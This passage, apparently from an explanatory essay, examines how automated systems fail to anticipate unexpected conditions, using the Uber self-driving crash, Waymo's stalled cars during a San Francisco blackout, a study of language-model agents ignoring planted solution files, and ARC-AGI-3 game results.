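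When the program did recognise an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for a full second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The program gave the operator no warning at the start of that second. By the end of it, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The system sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

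The main fallback was the operator in the driver's seat. She had spent 34% of the drive looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked back at the road about 1 second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. It described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

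Afterwards, Uber changed the program to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Keeping the history is a more general fix than adding jaywalkers to the model, because it also helps with other objects that don't fit the program's categories.

### San Francisco, 2025

Uber's program left out a condition, whereas Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals before its driverless taxis met them in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled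 up and some cars stood waiting in the road.

Just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco's coverage of a March 2026 city hearing. They stopped 1,593 times, counting only stops of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

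Here the omission was a correlation between requests, because a blackout makes many cars need help at the same time. To see why this matters, suppose each confirmation takes one minute and, on an ordinary day, each of the 800 cars asks about once an hour. Only the numbers of cars and staff are real. About 13 of the 70 staff are then busy. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 70 are busy at a given moment is far below one in a billion.

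Suppose that during a blackout each car requests confirmation after every five minutes of driving. With 800 cars and staff who can answer 70 requests a minute, each car gets an answer only once every 11.4 minutes (800/70) and spends more than five of those minutes in the queue. With 100 cars, only 17 of the staff would be busy. This fits Waymo's statement that it introduced the confirmations early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

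Asking a person was a safe fallback for any one car, but not for all of them together. No amount of data on how one car handles one dark signal would reveal this problem, just as data on first attempts can't reveal that some doors are locked.

Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so somebody might have to move them in a particular order. This is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The event that causes an alarm can also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks, which remote assistance may need, although Waymo's account attributes the delays to the backlog.

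Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without asking remote staff. This removes the surge in requests from one known cause. An earthquake might produce a different kind of surge, and Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles, argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle one. The number of remote staff per car would help outsiders judge this, but SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to disclose it at the hearing.

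Other shared causes appeared during 2026. In July, cars idling in a holiday traffic jam ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*), so waiting was a safe response only while the battery lasted.

In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy is a software update. The failure to follow hand signals also matters in blackouts, because police directed traffic at some intersections during the December outage, and a car that crosses dark intersections without requesting help has to recognise an officer's signals on its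 own.

### Language-model agents that overlook what they find

An agent built on a language model often has no separate mechanism for detecting surprises, so the model has to detect anything unexpected in its text log. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this by planting complete solutions where agents would come across them.

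The researchers used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, and AppWorld has everyday tasks such as managing email. In the first two, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted the solution as discovered if the file or command appeared in the agent's log, and as used if one of the agent's later commands referred to it. Each agent tried every task ten times.

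| Benchmark | Model | Runs with discovery | Runs with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% |
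| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore the solutions they discover in most runs. On Terminal-Bench this is true of gpt-oss-120b, but the other two models used about 63% of the solutions they found. The evidence is much stronger on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, agents responded in only 7% of runs even to a file whose name labeled it as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first.

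Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents had suspected a trap or preferred to do the work honestly by having a language model classify their written reasoning after each discovery they didn't use. It found no case of suspicion, and a stated preference for the agent's own approach in at most 4.9% of cases. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of cases. Written reasoning may not include everything that influences a model, but other results also suggest that the agents failed to see that the solutions were relevant. When a message at the moment of discovery prompted gpt-oss-120b to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant, its use of the solution on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53%. With an instruction in the task to run the file, use rose to 95%.

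Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased use from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17% on SWE-Bench, but use stayed near zero on AppWorld.

Extra tools had the opposite effect. When gpt-oss-120b received a file editor as well as the command line, use on SWE-Bench fell from 17.4% to 11.3%, while its success rate rose from 46.9% to 50.9%. The editor is therefore an exception to the paper's claim that the settings which make agents more attentive also make them more successful. The claim did hold for the instructions that Engländer and colleagues tried, since telling the agent to investigate every file gave the best results on both measures.

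Training also affected how often agents used the planted solution. A version of Command A Reasoning trained only on AppWorld tasks used it in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a version trained on a wider range of tasks. The AppWorld-only version solved more tasks at the first attempt (44% against 35%), but the more broadly trained version solved slightly more with ten attempts per task. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents learn to look up what they expect to need because the environment never contradicts the plan in their training examples. Three attempts to train agents to respond to unexpected information did not increase use of the planted solution.

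All these models date from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since, so the rates may not apply to current agents. A planted solution is also a helpful surprise, and an agent that overlooks one might still react to an error message. Still, the experiments show a failure that better sensors would not fix, because the information was already in the agent's log.

### Discovering the rules of a game

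ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% with a different one. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

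Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with the other harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features tripled the scores of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that loses what it worked out from earlier moves has to work it out again or act without it, like the robot that doesn't remember its failed push at a door.

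With its memory preserved and at the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. An agent can therefore build a model of unfamiliar rules quickly, at least in these games. But an ARC-AGI-3 player knows from the start that the rules are unknown and that the task is to find them. The agents that overlooked planted solutions had no reason to think they were missing anything. A high score is good evidence that an agent can add a missing variable once it is looking for one, but much weaker evidence that it will notice when to look. Astra is also newer than the models that Engländer and colleagues tested, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the tests and how much from the models.

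In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents vary their actions without improving a model of their environment, because the network doesn't change while the agent works. They want agents to keep explicit predictions, update them from observations and choose actions that will improve them. They accept that the predictions could be stored outside the network, and leave open whether a network can do some of this within its context.

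Astra did part of this in another ARC Prize test, in which it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving patrols, it wrote a model of how the patrols move and a script that compared the model's predictions with what Astra observed. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so a single mismatch proves that the model is wrong. On a street or in a courtyard, where even correct models make errors, the script would need an error threshold, and its designer would have to choose between late alarms and false alarms.
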